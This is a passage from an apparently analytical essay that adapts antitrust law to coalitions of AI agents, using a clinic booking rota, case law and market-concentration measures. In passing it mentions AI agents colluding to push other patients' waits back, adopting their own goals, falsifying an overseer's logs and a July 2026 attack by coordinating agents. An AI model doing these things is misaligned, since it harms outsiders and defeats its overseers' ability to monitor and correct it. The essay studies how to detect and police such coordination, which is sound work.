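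European courts apply a stricter test. In *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice considered a default fee that a shop's bank paid to the cardholder's bank on each purchase. MasterCard argued that the fee was ancillary to its payment system. The Court held that the fee could count as ancillary only if the system would be impossible to run without it, not just harder to run or less profitable. MasterCard lost because a rule forbidding banks to set charges after a purchase would have kept the system working without the fee.

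The American and European doctrines may differ in strictness partly because they have different consequences. An American defendant who proves that a restraint is ancillary gets a fuller review but can still lose. In Europe, an ancillary restraint falls outside Article 101(1). Parties who fail the European test can still seek an exemption, which requires the restraint to be indispensable to its benefits.

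Atlas would probably have failed the European test, since its van line was operating before the new policy. AMN's case would have depended on whether it was "less willing" to share work or "unwilling", which Smith did not have to decide. Mitchel's bakehouse would probably pass, because European courts also accept that the buyer of a business needs some protection from the seller, though they limit that protection. In *Remia* (1985), the seller of a Dutch sauce business had promised not to compete for ten years, and the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision to allow only four.

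### Decisions about the venture's own business

Judges do not apply the ancillary restraints test to every decision a joint venture makes. In 1998 Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States in a venture called Equilon, and shared its profits and risks. Equilon sold petrol under both brand names at a single price. Petrol station owners sued, and an appeals court asked the companies to explain why the venture needed to charge the same price for both brands. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because setting the price of its own products was a core activity of a lawful venture. The companies therefore did not have to show that the single price was ancillary.

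Cartel members could exploit this by presenting themselves as a venture, or by adding a cartel agreement to a useful contract. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong enforcement, warns about this in comments to the American antitrust agencies, which are considering new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It argues that a restraint does not escape the per se rule just because it is part of an efficient venture. In its view, a judge should first ask whether the restraint has a working connection to the venture, and then whether it is necessary. The Institute also wants defendants to prove both points with evidence, and it criticises several courts for deciding them from the complaint alone.

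The warning is still needed. A 2026 legal update for the chemicals industry on Mondaq cites the trial judge's ruling in the McDonald's case to support treating such clauses as ancillary, although Easterbrook's court vacated that ruling in 2023.

One of the Institute's arguments is less convincing. McDonald's had removed its no-poaching clause by the time of the lawsuit, and the Institute takes this as proof that the clause was separable from the rest of the franchise contract. The removal shows that an established chain can manage without the clause, but not whether restaurants would have paid to train their staff without it when they first joined the chain, which is the relevant time under Smith's approach.

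### Less restrictive alternatives

A restraint may help a genuine project and still be broader than the project requires. Judges test for this by looking for a less restrictive alternative, which would achieve the same benefit while limiting the parties less or doing less harm to outsiders.

American courts usually consider less restrictive alternatives at the third step of the rule of reason, where the challenger has to show that one exists. In AMN's case, the American government asked the court to consider them earlier, when the defendant was still trying to prove that its restraint was ancillary. Smith refused. This matters because the burden of proof is on the defendant at the earlier stage and on the challenger at the later one. Under his approach, the 400 clinic patients outside the rota would have to design a better one, even though the booking agents have most of the data they would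 need.

The alternative must also be "virtually as effective" as the restraint without costing significantly more, as a federal appeals court held in *O'Bannon v. NCAA* (2015). American colleges had agreed not to pay athletes beyond a scholarship, and argued that this preserved the appeal of amateur sport. The court accepted that larger scholarships, up to the full cost of attending college, would preserve it equally well. It rejected a second proposal, to let colleges also pay athletes up to $5,000 a year in deferred cash, because cash payments would undermine the amateur status the colleges wanted to protect.

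In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court warned that a skilled lawyer can imagine a less restrictive version of most joint arrangements, and said that businesses therefore need not choose the least restrictive means available. To guard against hindsight, the agencies' guidelines of 2000, withdrawn in December 2024, limited the comparison to alternatives that were practical when the parties made their agreement.

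### An alternative to the clinic's rota

The rota's main project would be reducing double bookings. Taking turns limits what each agent can book independently and reduces double bookings, so Bork and Smith would probably have treated it as ancillary. A European judge probably would not, because the clinic was able to run without the rota, and a shared calendar might prevent double bookings without turn-taking. *Dagher* doesn't help the agents either, because they have not merged into one booking service that shares gains and losses. Each still works for its own 50 patients.

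Suppose that 40% of the slots stayed outside the rota, open to everyone. The members' patients would wait 16 days and the others 20.

| | No rota | Full rota | 40% of slots left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the members' 600 patients | 20 days | 14 days | 16 days |
| Wait for the other 400 patients | 20 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| Patient-days saved by the 600 | 0 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Patient-days lost by the 400 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
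| Net saving | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The alternative gives the members' patients only two-thirds of what they gain from the full rota, so it is not virtually as effective for them. It is exactly as effective for all 1,000 patients together, because the 1,200 patient-days that the members' patients give up are the ones the full rota takes from everyone else. Bork's limit also applies here, because extending the rota to the last 40% of slots moves some of the waiting from one group of patients to another without reducing the clinic's total waiting time.

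Taft offers some support for counting everyone. He quoted an English judge, Baron Parke, who said that courts uphold partial restraints because they benefit the public at large, not because they suit the person who obtained the promise. On that view, the agents cannot defend the full rota just by showing that their own patients prefer it.

The two totals are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If leaving slots open brought back some double bookings, so that the members' patients waited 17 days, the net saving would fall to 1,800 patient-days. The alternative would then be 75% as effective for the clinic as a whole, and an American judge would probably reject it, even though it would spare the other 400 patients a longer wait.

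The agents would have little reason to object that the 40% figure comes from hindsight. The 400 patients outside the rota are 40% of the clinic's patients, so 40% is one of the first figures anyone would try.

### What counts as the main project for AI agents

Firms usually write a contract, which gives a judge some evidence of what they are trying to do together. AI agents get instructions from the people who deploy them, their users have their own wishes, and the agents may adopt new goals as they work. A judge could treat any of these as the main project, and the outcome of the case can depend on which one the judge picks.

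The assigned task is the easiest to check because somebody wrote it down before the agents began to coordinate, but many tasks are open-ended. If an agent's task is to get its patients the earliest possible appointments, almost any rota that moves them forward serves the task, even one that works entirely by pushing other patients back. Like the pipe makers' appeal to reasonable prices, an instruction to maximise something gives a judge no way to tell how much restraint is enough.

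Users' goals may be closer to what people care about. A patient who wants an early appointment may not want it at the expense of someone who is sicker. But the 600 patients never agreed on a common goal, and if someone asks them afterwards, they may approve of the rota simply because it shortened their wait.

The test would be nearly useless if any goal the agents adopted counted as a joint project, since agents that coordinate usually share some aim that their coordination serves. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack had a joint project in this sense.

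It seems best to start from the assigned task, but to count it as a joint project only if it has a specific intended result that the people behind all the agents approved. "Reduce double bookings" would qualify, but "get the best slots" would not. Goals that the agents adopted themselves would count only once those people approved them. The project would also have to be legitimate, and AI developers who said their pact was for safety would still have to show that safety is an accepted justification under competition law.

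The people who deployed the agents should have to prove all this, much as McDonald's has to prove its defence. Smith's focus on the time of the agreement also needs adjusting for agents that can renegotiate within minutes. Each revision could count as a new agreement, so that the agents could not keep relying on a reason that held only when they first agreed.

### Rerunning the agents without the restraint

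No court could rerun the market for travelling nurses without AMN's clause, but an investigator may be able to do something close to that with AI agents. If the clinic had saved the booking agents' state just before they agreed on the rota, the investigator could restart them from that point several times with the same patient requests. Some runs would use the full rota, some would leave 40% of slots open and some would have no rota. Comparing waits and double bookings across the runs would show how much of the benefit depends on taking turns. Tran and Yu used a similar method when they cloned a simulated market to see how sellers respond to a price cut.

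Agents that are told not to take turns may find a substitute, such as dividing up the days of the week. The investigator would then be comparing one restraint with another. The judges in *MasterCard* faced a similar problem and allowed a comparison with a system that had a different rule, as long as that system was realistic. For the clinic, it would make sense to run one replay that allows substitutes and one that blocks them. Both replays would also have to reproduce how patients and staff respond to different waits, which the agents' saved state does not contain.

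Reruns are less useful when a restraint is needed to persuade people to join a project. AMN's defence was that it might not have shared its work without Aya's promise. A rerun starts with agents that are already running, so it can't show whether their owners would have paid for them without the restraint. Whether they would have hardly matters for a booking rota that costs almost nothing to set up, but it could decide the case if several companies had each paid millions to train a shared model.

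Cheap reruns also make hindsight more dangerous. Suppose an investigator tries 20 alternatives that are really no better than the rota, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The investigator should therefore test the winning alternative again on a fresh set of runs. The alternative should also be one that somebody could reasonably have found when the agents made their agreement. That condition protects firms from being judged in hindsight, but it may protect AI agents much less. If the booking agents could have found the version of the rota with open slots by running a few minutes of simulations before adopting one, they had a practical alternative from the start.

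## Screen out coalitions too weak to do harm

A restraint that survives the earlier tests may still come from parties too small to hurt anyone. Suppose two of a city's 200 bakeries buy a shared oven and agree to run it only on weekdays. Customers who want fresh bread on Sunday can go to the other 198. The two bakeries lack market power, which is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing too many customers for the change to be profitable. American judges usually ask about market power before they weigh harms against benefits, because a restraint is unlikely to do much harm without it.

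The best-known argument for this order comes from Easterbrook's *Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Courts make mistakes about unfamiliar business practices, and Easterbrook argued that wrongly condemning a useful practice does more lasting harm than wrongly allowing a harmful one. The precedent deters every other firm from using the useful practice, and customers may lose its benefits for good, whereas the high prices from a harmful practice attract new competitors, who gradually undo the damage. He therefore wanted plaintiffs to pass a series of filters before a court began a full inquiry. The first was market power. The court would also check whether the defendants could profit by harming consumers, whether the whole industry had adopted the same practice, whether output had fallen, and whether the plaintiff was a competitor, who might be suing because the defendants had become more efficient.

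The claim about new competitors is the weaker part of the argument. They can take decades to arrive, particularly where customers stay with a service because everyone else uses it. At the free clinic they might never arrive, because longer waits don't create a profit that would attract them. But a filter also saves the cost of a review, whether or not new competitors arrive. In the error-cost calculation for outright bans, a review cost 10 units, not counting the reviewer's mistakes. If a coalition can do at most 10 units of damage, leaving it alone is never worse than reviewing it, even if every such coalition is harmful.

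### What a low market share buys

Competition authorities apply this filter through numerical thresholds called safe harbours. If an agreement falls below the threshold, they presume it lawful or do not examine it. The four best-known safe harbours use the parties' combined market share, but they offer different degrees of protection.

| Safe harbour | Highest combined share | What the parties get |
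|---|---|---|
| US collaboration guidelines, 2000 (withdrawn in 2024) | 20% | The federal agencies would normally not challenge the agreement, but private plaintiffs still could |
| EU regulation on research agreements, 2023 | 25% for competitors | A binding exemption, so the parties need not prove the four conditions of Article 101(3) |
| EU regulation on specialisation agreements, 2023 | 20% | The same kind of exemption |
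| EU notice on minor agreements, 2014 | 10% for competitors | The Commission treats the effect on competition as too small for Article 101(1), but national courts need not agree |

In a specialisation agreement, one firm stops making a product and buys it from the other, or the two make it together. Both European regulations set conditions besides market share and give the parties a two-year grace period if their share later rises above the threshold.

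The 2000 guidelines had a second safety zone, for research. The agencies would normally leave a joint research project alone if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar research, whatever the market share of the participants. This is a useful precedent for AI agents because they, like research that has not yet produced anything, have no sales to measure.

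None of these safe harbours covers a naked agreement to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The American one also excluded collaborations that amounted to mergers. The Court of Justice confirmed the European position in *Expedia* (2012), where Expedia claimed that the French authority had overestimated the market share of an online travel agency it had set up with the French state railway. The Court held that an agreement with an anticompetitive object restricts competition appreciably whatever the parties' market share, provided it may affect trade between member states. It would make sense to treat AI agents the same way, so that two agents that falsify an overseer's logs are not exempt because they are only two out of a thousand.

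### The American guidelines since 2024

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They said the guidelines had fallen behind the case law and relied on "outdated analytical methods" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*). They also objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented as an FTC commissioner, now chairs the FTC, and in February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) lists the subjects they wanted comments on by 24 April, including algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing.

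The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, asked the agencies to restore the 20% safety zone and add a 25% zone for research, with a two-year grace period like Europe's. It argues that firms underinvest in research because competitors learn from the results without paying, and that joint projects help to correct this. In its example, a research venture whose members hold 22% of a market may be lawful in both Europe and the United States, but European firms can confirm that quickly, while American firms have to pay for a legal review or give up the project.

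ICLE answers the objection about statutes well by pointing out that a safety zone describes which cases the agencies will spend money on and gives nobody immunity. Its case for choosing 20% is weaker, because it explains why small firms rarely have market power but offers no data on the market share at which the danger begins. Its AI examples also fit the proposal poorly. ICLE cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unsure how much they may tell one another about attempts to copy their models. Together, those three companies would probably have more than 25% of any market for advanced AI models, so neither safety zone would cover them.

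The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia want the agencies to rely more on case-by-case review. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, they accept much of the 2000 framework but oppose exceptions for particular industries. They also oppose automatic protection for exchanges of old or aggregated data, which earlier health-care statements had offered.

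As of mid-November 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines. The Justice Department has revived its business review letters, so firms can again ask for its opinion on a specific plan (Phelan, Folio and Worth, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*, 2026). In September, the department was also reportedly considering guidance on cooperation over AI safety (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a special exemption for such cooperation, but many wanted guidance.

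### How concentrated the clinic is

Market share describes one firm or group. To describe a whole market, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of everyone's percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The index runs from nearly 0, when a market has a great many tiny firms, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure.

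If we measure shares by patients, each of the clinic's twelve booking agents has 5% and each of the 400 other patients has 0.1%. Before the rota,

$$\text{HHI} = 12 \times 5^2 + 400 \times 0.1^2 = 304,$$

which is about as diffuse as 33 equal actors. If the coalition counts as a single actor,

$$\text{HHI} = 60^2 + 400 \times 0.1^2 = 3{,}604,$$

which is equivalent to fewer than three. For comparison, the American merger guidelines of 2023 presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

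The second figure somewhat overstates how united the agents are, since each could leave the rota. Even so, the coalition's 60% share is far above every safe harbour. On share alone, two booking agents could have cooperated under the 10% threshold, four under the 20% and five under the 25%.

### A share of what?

The agents' share would be very different if the investigator counted something other than patients. The twelve agents make up about 3% of the 412 parties trying to book, which is below every threshold. But their share of messages or computing power could approach 100%, because the other patients send few messages and use hardly any computing power.

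Antitrust economists work out where customers would turn by imagining that one firm controls every product in a proposed market. If that firm could profitably raise the price by about 5%, the market is wide enough. If not, they add the closest substitute and try again. For AI agents, an analyst could ask which resources a single agent would have to control to make outsiders lastingly worse off. At the clinic, those resources are appointment slots, possibly including those at other free clinics nearby. The rota added three days to the wait, whereas a 5% increase in a 20-day wait would be one day.

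The same question helps to choose a measure elsewhere:

- Compute is the natural measure when agents queue for a shared cluster, because an agent that takes more of it delays the others.
- Votes are better when agents decide something jointly.
- Access rights matter when some agents can open a database or approve a payment and others cannot.
- Completed tasks come closest to a firm's sales, but a high share may only mean that an agent works quickly.
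- Messages are usually a poor measure, unless the channel itself is scarce or people rely on it for information.

### Small shares with a lot of power

Even a well-chosen share can be a poor measure of influence. If three agents have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so the agent with 2% of the votes has as much influence over the result as either of the others.

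Credentials can widen the gap between share of work and power even further. Suppose 50 agents maintain a piece of software and do equal amounts of work, but only two of them hold the credential needed to release an update. If those two coordinate, their combined share of the work is 4% and the HHI rises from 200 to 208, yet they can block every update. An investigator who counted credentials instead of work would see that the pair controls all of them, but someone must first notice that the credential matters.

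Nominally separate agents that share one model cause a different problem. Suppose the booking agents had never agreed on a rota, but all ran on the same model and reacted to a free slot in the same way. Legally they would still be twelve parties, and the HHI would be 304. If their choices always matched, it would be more accurate to count them as one party, which gives an HHI of 3,604. If the agents were split evenly among three models, counting each model's four agents as one party would give 1,204.

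Grouping agents by model can also overstate their unity, because copies with different instructions and data may behave differently. A better test would put the agents in the same situations and measure how often they make the same choice for the same reason. Agents that all take the earliest free slot may just be doing what any sensible agent would do. How alike the agents are matters for a screen because there is some evidence that larger and more varied groups collude less, and using twelve copies of one model makes a group larger but not more varied.

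### Would anything change if the coalition withdrew?

Electricity regulators have dealt with a similar mismatch between market share and market power. Electricity is expensive to store, so on a hot afternoon a city may need nearly every power station it has. If demand is 97 units and total capacity is 100, a company with only 5 units can set its own price, because the others can supply just 95. The American energy regulator, FERC, has therefore used both a 20% market-share screen and a pivotal-supplier screen, which checks whether the market could meet peak demand without the company's spare capacity.

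A coalition of AI agents would be pivotal if the outcome for outsiders changed when its members stopped coordinating but kept working separately. The two agents with the release credential are pivotal, despite their 4% share. So is the rota, because the other 400 patients would wait less without it. The test has to assume that the agents keep working, because if the twelve agents left the clinic and took their 600 patients with them, everyone else's wait would fall sharply, as it would if any large group of patients left.

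A pivotality test can miss coalitions when two of them block the same thing. Suppose a payment needs approval from each of two pairs of agents, and both pairs have agreed to refuse. If either pair stopped coordinating, the other would still block the payment, so neither looks pivotal. An investigator can detect this by testing what would happen if both pairs stopped coordinating, but with ten coalitions there are 1,023 combinations to test.

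The test can also take too much work for a screen. When a coalition's power comes from a voting rule or a list of credentials, an investigator can identify it in minutes. At the clinic, somebody would have to rerun the agents without the rota, which is already much of the work of a full review. The test would also need a minimum size of effect that counts, since almost any coordination changes something for somebody.

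### Can outsiders go elsewhere?

Market share partly indicates whether customers can leave, because a firm with many rivals usually has customers who can. Checking this directly often takes less work than testing pivotality. If another free clinic could see the 400 patients after 21 days, the rota could delay each of them by at most one day instead of three. That limit holds only if the other clinic has room for them, they can travel there and they know that their wait has grown. An average can hide patients who have no alternative, so a screen should look at those least able to leave. The other clinic must also be independent, which it would not be if the same agents ran a rota there too.

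The booking agents have less reason than a firm to worry about people leaving. A shop that raises its prices loses money when customers leave, but when other patients leave the clinic's waiting list, the agents' own patients move up. Being able to leave therefore protects the patients who can do so, but gives the agents no reason to treat those who can't any better.

A workable screen for AI agents would probably clear a coalition only if it has a small share of what outsiders need, holds no veto or exclusive credential, and leaves outsiders a realistic alternative. An administrator could check these conditions without rerunning anything, and use the pivotality test only for doubtful cases.

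Coalitions that are each too small to do harm can do harm together. Six separate rotas of two booking agents would each cover 10% of the patients and stay within the European threshold for minor agreements, although together they would cover 60%. The European notice partly addresses this by lowering the threshold to 5% where parallel agreements by different suppliers or distributors together shut others out of a market. The Commission considers such an effect unlikely if the agreements cover less than 30% of the market. By analogy, all six rotas would fail the lower threshold because each covers more than 5% of the patients.

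The two-year grace period would suit agents poorly. It keeps a successful venture from suddenly losing its protection, but a rota of agents could grow from two members to twelve within minutes. The administrator would do better to repeat the screen whenever a coalition gains a member or a credential.

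## Weigh harms and benefits under the American rule of reason

A coalition strong enough to hurt outsiders may still do more good than harm, so the judge has to find out what its restraint does. American courts do this under the rule of reason. The classic statement of it is in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), a case about the city's grain exchange. After the afternoon session closed, the exchange's "call rule" let members trade grain on its way to Chicago only at the closing price until the next morning. The government considered this price fixing. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the call rule in an opinion by Justice Brandeis. The call rule covered only part of the day and a small part of the grain trade, and it drew trading into an open session where everyone could see the prices.

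Brandeis wrote that a restraint is lawful if it "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" and unlawful if it suppresses competition. To decide, a judge should look at the particular business, its condition before and after the restraint, the restraint's history and purpose, and its actual or probable effects. Brandeis did not say how to weigh these factors or who has to prove what.

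### The steps and who has to prove them

Later courts turned the open list into a sequence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and repeated it in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021):

1. The challenger proves that the restraint substantially harms competition. The proof can be direct, such as higher prices or lower output, or indirect, such as market power combined with a reason to expect harm.
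2. The defendant shows that the restraint also has a benefit for competition.
3. The challenger shows that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

The *American Express* case ended at the first step. The company forbade shops to steer customers toward cheaper cards, and the states that sued showed that shops paid higher fees. But the Court required evidence of harm to shops and cardholders taken together, because a card network serves both. In *Alston*, the athletes got through all three steps in their challenge to limits on education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships. Alston & Bird (2021), a law firm that only shares a name with the case, quotes the Court's warning that the steps "do not represent a rote checklist".

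The outcome is unclear if the defendant proves a benefit and the challenger finds no better way to get it. Suppose a restraint costs buyers $10 million and gives them a $1 million benefit they could not get otherwise. If the inquiry stops after the third step, the restraint is allowed, although buyers are $9 million worse off. A judge who went on to a fourth step and weighed the harm against the benefit would find it unlawful.

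American appeals courts disagree about whether the test includes this fourth step, balancing harms against benefits. Carrier and Lemley (2025) report in *Rule or Reason?* that the Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits include it, the First, Second and Sixth now leave it out, and several others include it but skip the search for an alternative. Carrier and Lemley want courts to use all four steps. They point out that the Supreme Court omitted balancing only in passing, in two cases that did not require it, and that all three authorities the Court cited for the sequence in *American Express* include balancing. The American Antitrust Institute has asked the federal agencies to recognise the fourth step in any new guidelines.

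Courts have some reason to avoid balancing. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit cited Taft's warning about a "sea of doubt" and treated the fourth step, balancing, as little more than a brief confirmation of the third. Judges who do balance rarely have a common unit for comparing harms and benefits. In *County of Tuolumne v. Sonora Community Hospital* (2001), a hospital that held the whole local market set training requirements for caesareans that shut out family doctors. The court found that the requirements harmed competition, but concluded without any figures that better patient care offset the harm. The fourth step still seems worth keeping, because without it a trivial benefit can excuse a large harm.

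### The quick look

Sometimes a restraint looks so harmful that a judge starts at the second step, a shortened inquiry known as a *quick look*. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the NCAA, which runs American college sports, had a television plan that limited how many football games each college could show and influenced what the networks paid. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because college sports cannot exist without some common rules. But the plan openly restricted price and output, so the Court required the NCAA to justify it even without a detailed study of the market. The NCAA argued that the plan protected ticket sales and kept teams evenly matched, but could not support either claim.

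The Court limited the use of short reviews in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association's rules made it very hard for dentists to advertise general discounts or the quality of their work, and the FTC had condemned the rules after a short review. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the harm was not obvious enough to condemn them without a fuller inquiry. Patients cannot easily judge a dentist's work, so the rules might have protected them from misleading advertisements. In the fuller inquiry that followed, the FTC had to supply evidence of the rules' effects. *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 2009) recounts that the lower court ruled for the dentists, partly because the FTC had never measured any rise in price or fall in output.

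A quick look can also favour the defendant. The NCAA asked for one in *Alston*, and Gorsuch (2021), writing for the Court, accepted that a short review sometimes shows a restraint is harmless. He refused to give one to the NCAA, which had monopoly power over the athletes' market. Leslie (2022), in *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval*, nevertheless expects this part of the opinion to help future defendants far more than the athletes' victory will help future plaintiffs.

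### The Northeast Alliance

In July 2020 American Airlines and JetBlue announced the Northeast Alliance, an agreement to run most of their flights to and from Boston and New York almost as one airline. They planned schedules together, pooled airport gates and take-off slots, and shared revenue so that neither would mind whose plane a passenger chose. Each still set its own fares. They had been competing on 29 nonstop routes in the region. Together with Delta and United, they carried over 80% of Boston's domestic traffic and over 70% of New York's.

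The Justice Department, six states and the District of Columbia sued in September 2021. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the airlines in May 2023 after a month-long trial. The appeal ruling, *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* (Kayatta, 2024), sets out his findings.

At the first step, Sorokin found direct evidence of harm. In at least thirteen markets, the partners had assigned the route to one airline and the other had left. On routes both still flew, they had stopped running rival flights at the same time of day. JetBlue, known for disrupting its larger rivals, had also lost some of its independence. Sorokin thought assigning routes closely resembled market division, but he did not apply the per se rule.

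At the second step, the airlines argued that together they could compete better with Delta. Sorokin replied that this was a benefit to the airlines, and that Delta had barely reacted. American also claimed nearly 50 new routes, but its evidence was the airlines' own slide decks. Some of the growth in New York used aircraft the airlines would otherwise have flown elsewhere, and some would have happened without the alliance. Sorokin entirely rejected the opinions of three of the airlines' four experts. The one arguable benefit left was more flexible loyalty schemes, which he considered tiny compared with the harm.

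The third step was easy to decide because American already had a less restrictive arrangement with Alaska Airlines on the West Coast. That partnership let passengers of one airline book seats on the other and share loyalty benefits, but the two airlines still set their schedules separately on routes they both flew. Sorokin also found that the alliance's harms outweighed its benefits, so it would have failed a fourth step too.

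JetBlue left the alliance soon after the ruling. American appealed, arguing among other things that Sorokin had given the alliance only a quick look. Kayatta, writing for the First Circuit, found this hard to accept after a trial with more than a thousand exhibits. He also gave little weight to the label "joint venture", since price fixers could call themselves one. At the third step, he allowed a challenger to show either that a less restrictive alternative existed or that the harms outweighed the benefits, so the First Circuit does not ignore balancing as completely as Carrier and Lemley suggest.

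In a brief supporting American, the International Center for Law & Economics had argued that Sorokin confused the loss of one competitor with a loss of competition. Kayatta's ruling avoids that objection because he relied on the finding that output fell and did not decide whether losing one competitor would have been enough. American then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* urged it not to, and the Court declined in June 2025. By then JetBlue had announced a partnership with United that linked their loyalty programs but kept schedules and fares separate, which suggests that Sorokin's alternative was realistic.

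### How rule-of-reason cases end

Few challengers get as far as the government did against the airlines. Carrier surveyed federal courts' final decisions in rule-of-reason cases over three periods.

| Period | Final rulings | Challenger failed at the first step | Court balanced harms and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1977 to February 1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 |
| February 1999 to May 2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 |
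| May 2009 to February 2021 | 180 | about 99% | 1 |
| All three | 897 | 90% | 26 |

The 99% is inferred from the 809 first-step failures that Carrier and Lemley report across all three periods. The 97% at the start of their essay covers only the middle period, when 215 of 222 cases failed at the first step. In 98 of those 215 cases, the court relied at least partly on the defendant's lack of market power. Defendants won all 222 cases except one against Visa and MasterCard, which had barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

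Carrier and Lemley conclude that a test meant to weigh both sides has become a series of ways to dismiss cases. The American Antitrust Institute adds that some courts make the first step too hard by requiring challengers to disprove the defendant's claimed benefits before the defendant has proved any. It also complains that some defendants try to pass the second step just by naming a benefit.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that many of these cases may have been weak, which Carrier and Lemley concede is possible. *A Theory of Antitrust Limits* also calls the evidence for stricter enforcement disputable. In addition, the surveys cover only final rulings, so they omit cases that settled after a judge refused to dismiss the claim. Suppose 100 people sue, 60 lose at the first step, and 38 of the other 40 settle. A survey of final rulings would show that 60 of 62 cases, or 97%, failed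 at the first step, although 40% of all the claims survived it.

The surveys therefore cannot show how often courts dismiss good claims, but they do show that the first step decides most cases that reach a final ruling. Anyone adapting the test for AI agents should take particular care over what counts as evidence of harm and who has to produce it.

### Evidence of what agents did

The pandemic made it hard to measure how the Northeast Alliance affected passengers. One of the government's experts said so at trial, and another relied on a model that predicted pressure to raise fares. Nobody could repeat 2021 without the alliance, but running the booking agents with and without the rota could provide direct evidence of harm. If average waits vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of two days, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.9 days after ten runs of each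 kind, so a three-day increase would be hard to attribute to chance.

Logs are also useful for checking whether agents follow their own rules. At the end of 2021, JetBlue owed American more than $200 million under their revenue-sharing terms, but American accepted $27 million. Sorokin took this as a reason to doubt that the airlines would keep the promises meant to protect competition. AI agents can depart from a written protocol just as easily.

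At the clinic, the longer wait for the other 400 patients would be direct evidence of harm at the first step. But the average wait for all 1,000 patients fell from 20 days to 17.6. A judge who treated them as one group, as the Supreme Court did with shops and cardholders in *American Express*, might end the case there. If the case continued to the second step, the agents could point to fewer double bookings. They could not count the whole improvement in their own patients' waits, because a third of it came from making the others wait longer. Sorokin similarly refused to credit the airlines with growth that they had moved from other cities.

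### Who should carry the burden of proof

The passengers who lost flights did not have to sue the airlines themselves. Outsiders harmed by AI agents also need someone to act for them, since a patient whose wait grows by three days may never learn why. This advocate could be a person or another AI agent, but it should not work for any member of the coalition or run on the same model as one. It would need access to the logs and the power to demand reruns. Without these, it would be in the position of an ordinary plaintiff and would usually fail at the first step.

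American courts already make defendants prove the benefits of a restraint. The American Antitrust Institute quotes the antitrust scholar Andrew Gavil, who explains that defendants almost always control the evidence of those benefits. A coalition of AI agents may also control the evidence of harm. Anyone can look up which flights an airline has stopped running, but people outside the coalition usually cannot see the messages and saved states that would show why they ended up worse off.

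Suppose 30 of 100 coalitions are harmful, and outsiders who must prove harm can find enough evidence against only 10 of them. The other 20 escape. If the burden shifts and coalitions must prove that they are harmless, all 30 harmful ones fail, but so do some of the 70 harmless ones. The overseer wrongly stops seven if 10% of the harmless coalitions cannot prove their case, and 28 if 40% cannot. If stopping a harmless coalition is as bad as missing a harmful one, the shift is worthwhile as long as fewer than 20 of the 70 harmless coalitions, or about 29%, would fail.

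That figure could easily be higher. It is hard to prove that nobody was harmed, especially without a list of who might have been. A small project may lack full logs or have good reason to withhold them, such as patients' privacy. If complaints cost almost nothing to file, a rival could also submit hundreds to slow down a useful coalition or obtain its data. Such shifts also face legal opposition. *Against The Sliding Scale* criticises proposals by Gavil and the economist Steven Salop to treat more restraints as inherently suspect and to change what defendants must prove about benefits.

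The burden should still fall on the coalition when it holds all the evidence, but only after the advocate has shown some sign of harm that outsiders can observe, such as waits that grew longer soon after the agents began to coordinate. The coalition would then have to hand over its logs and a saved state, with private details hidden from the advocate. If it did not, the overseer would presume harm. Once the advocate had a complete record, the burden of proving harm would return to it, because the coalition would no longer hold evidence that the advocate lacked. A harmless coalition would therefore mainly have to keep good records, which is much easier than proving that it had hurt nobody. The overseer should collect those records itself where it can.

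All this has to happen quickly. Sorokin ruled 34 months after the airlines announced their alliance, and they had put about 80% of it into effect by the trial. An overseer of AI agents could immediately pause coordination that looks harmful and give the coalition a few hours or days to respond, depending on how fast the harm grows and whether it is reversible. A pause can also do harm, for example by bringing back double bookings at the clinic, so it should expire unless the overseer finds enough evidence to renew it. Any final ban should cover close substitutes, as Sorokin's did for the airlines.

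## Check the four European conditions for an exemption

A European authority would have judged the Northeast Alliance in two stages. First, it would have had to prove that the alliance restricted competition, by object or by effect, compared with what the airlines would have done without it. The airlines could then have claimed an exemption under Article 101(3) by proving that the alliance met four conditions. The first stage does not involve weighing benefits against harms, and benefits matter there only if they are significant and specific enough to cast doubt on whether an agreement is harmful by its nature.

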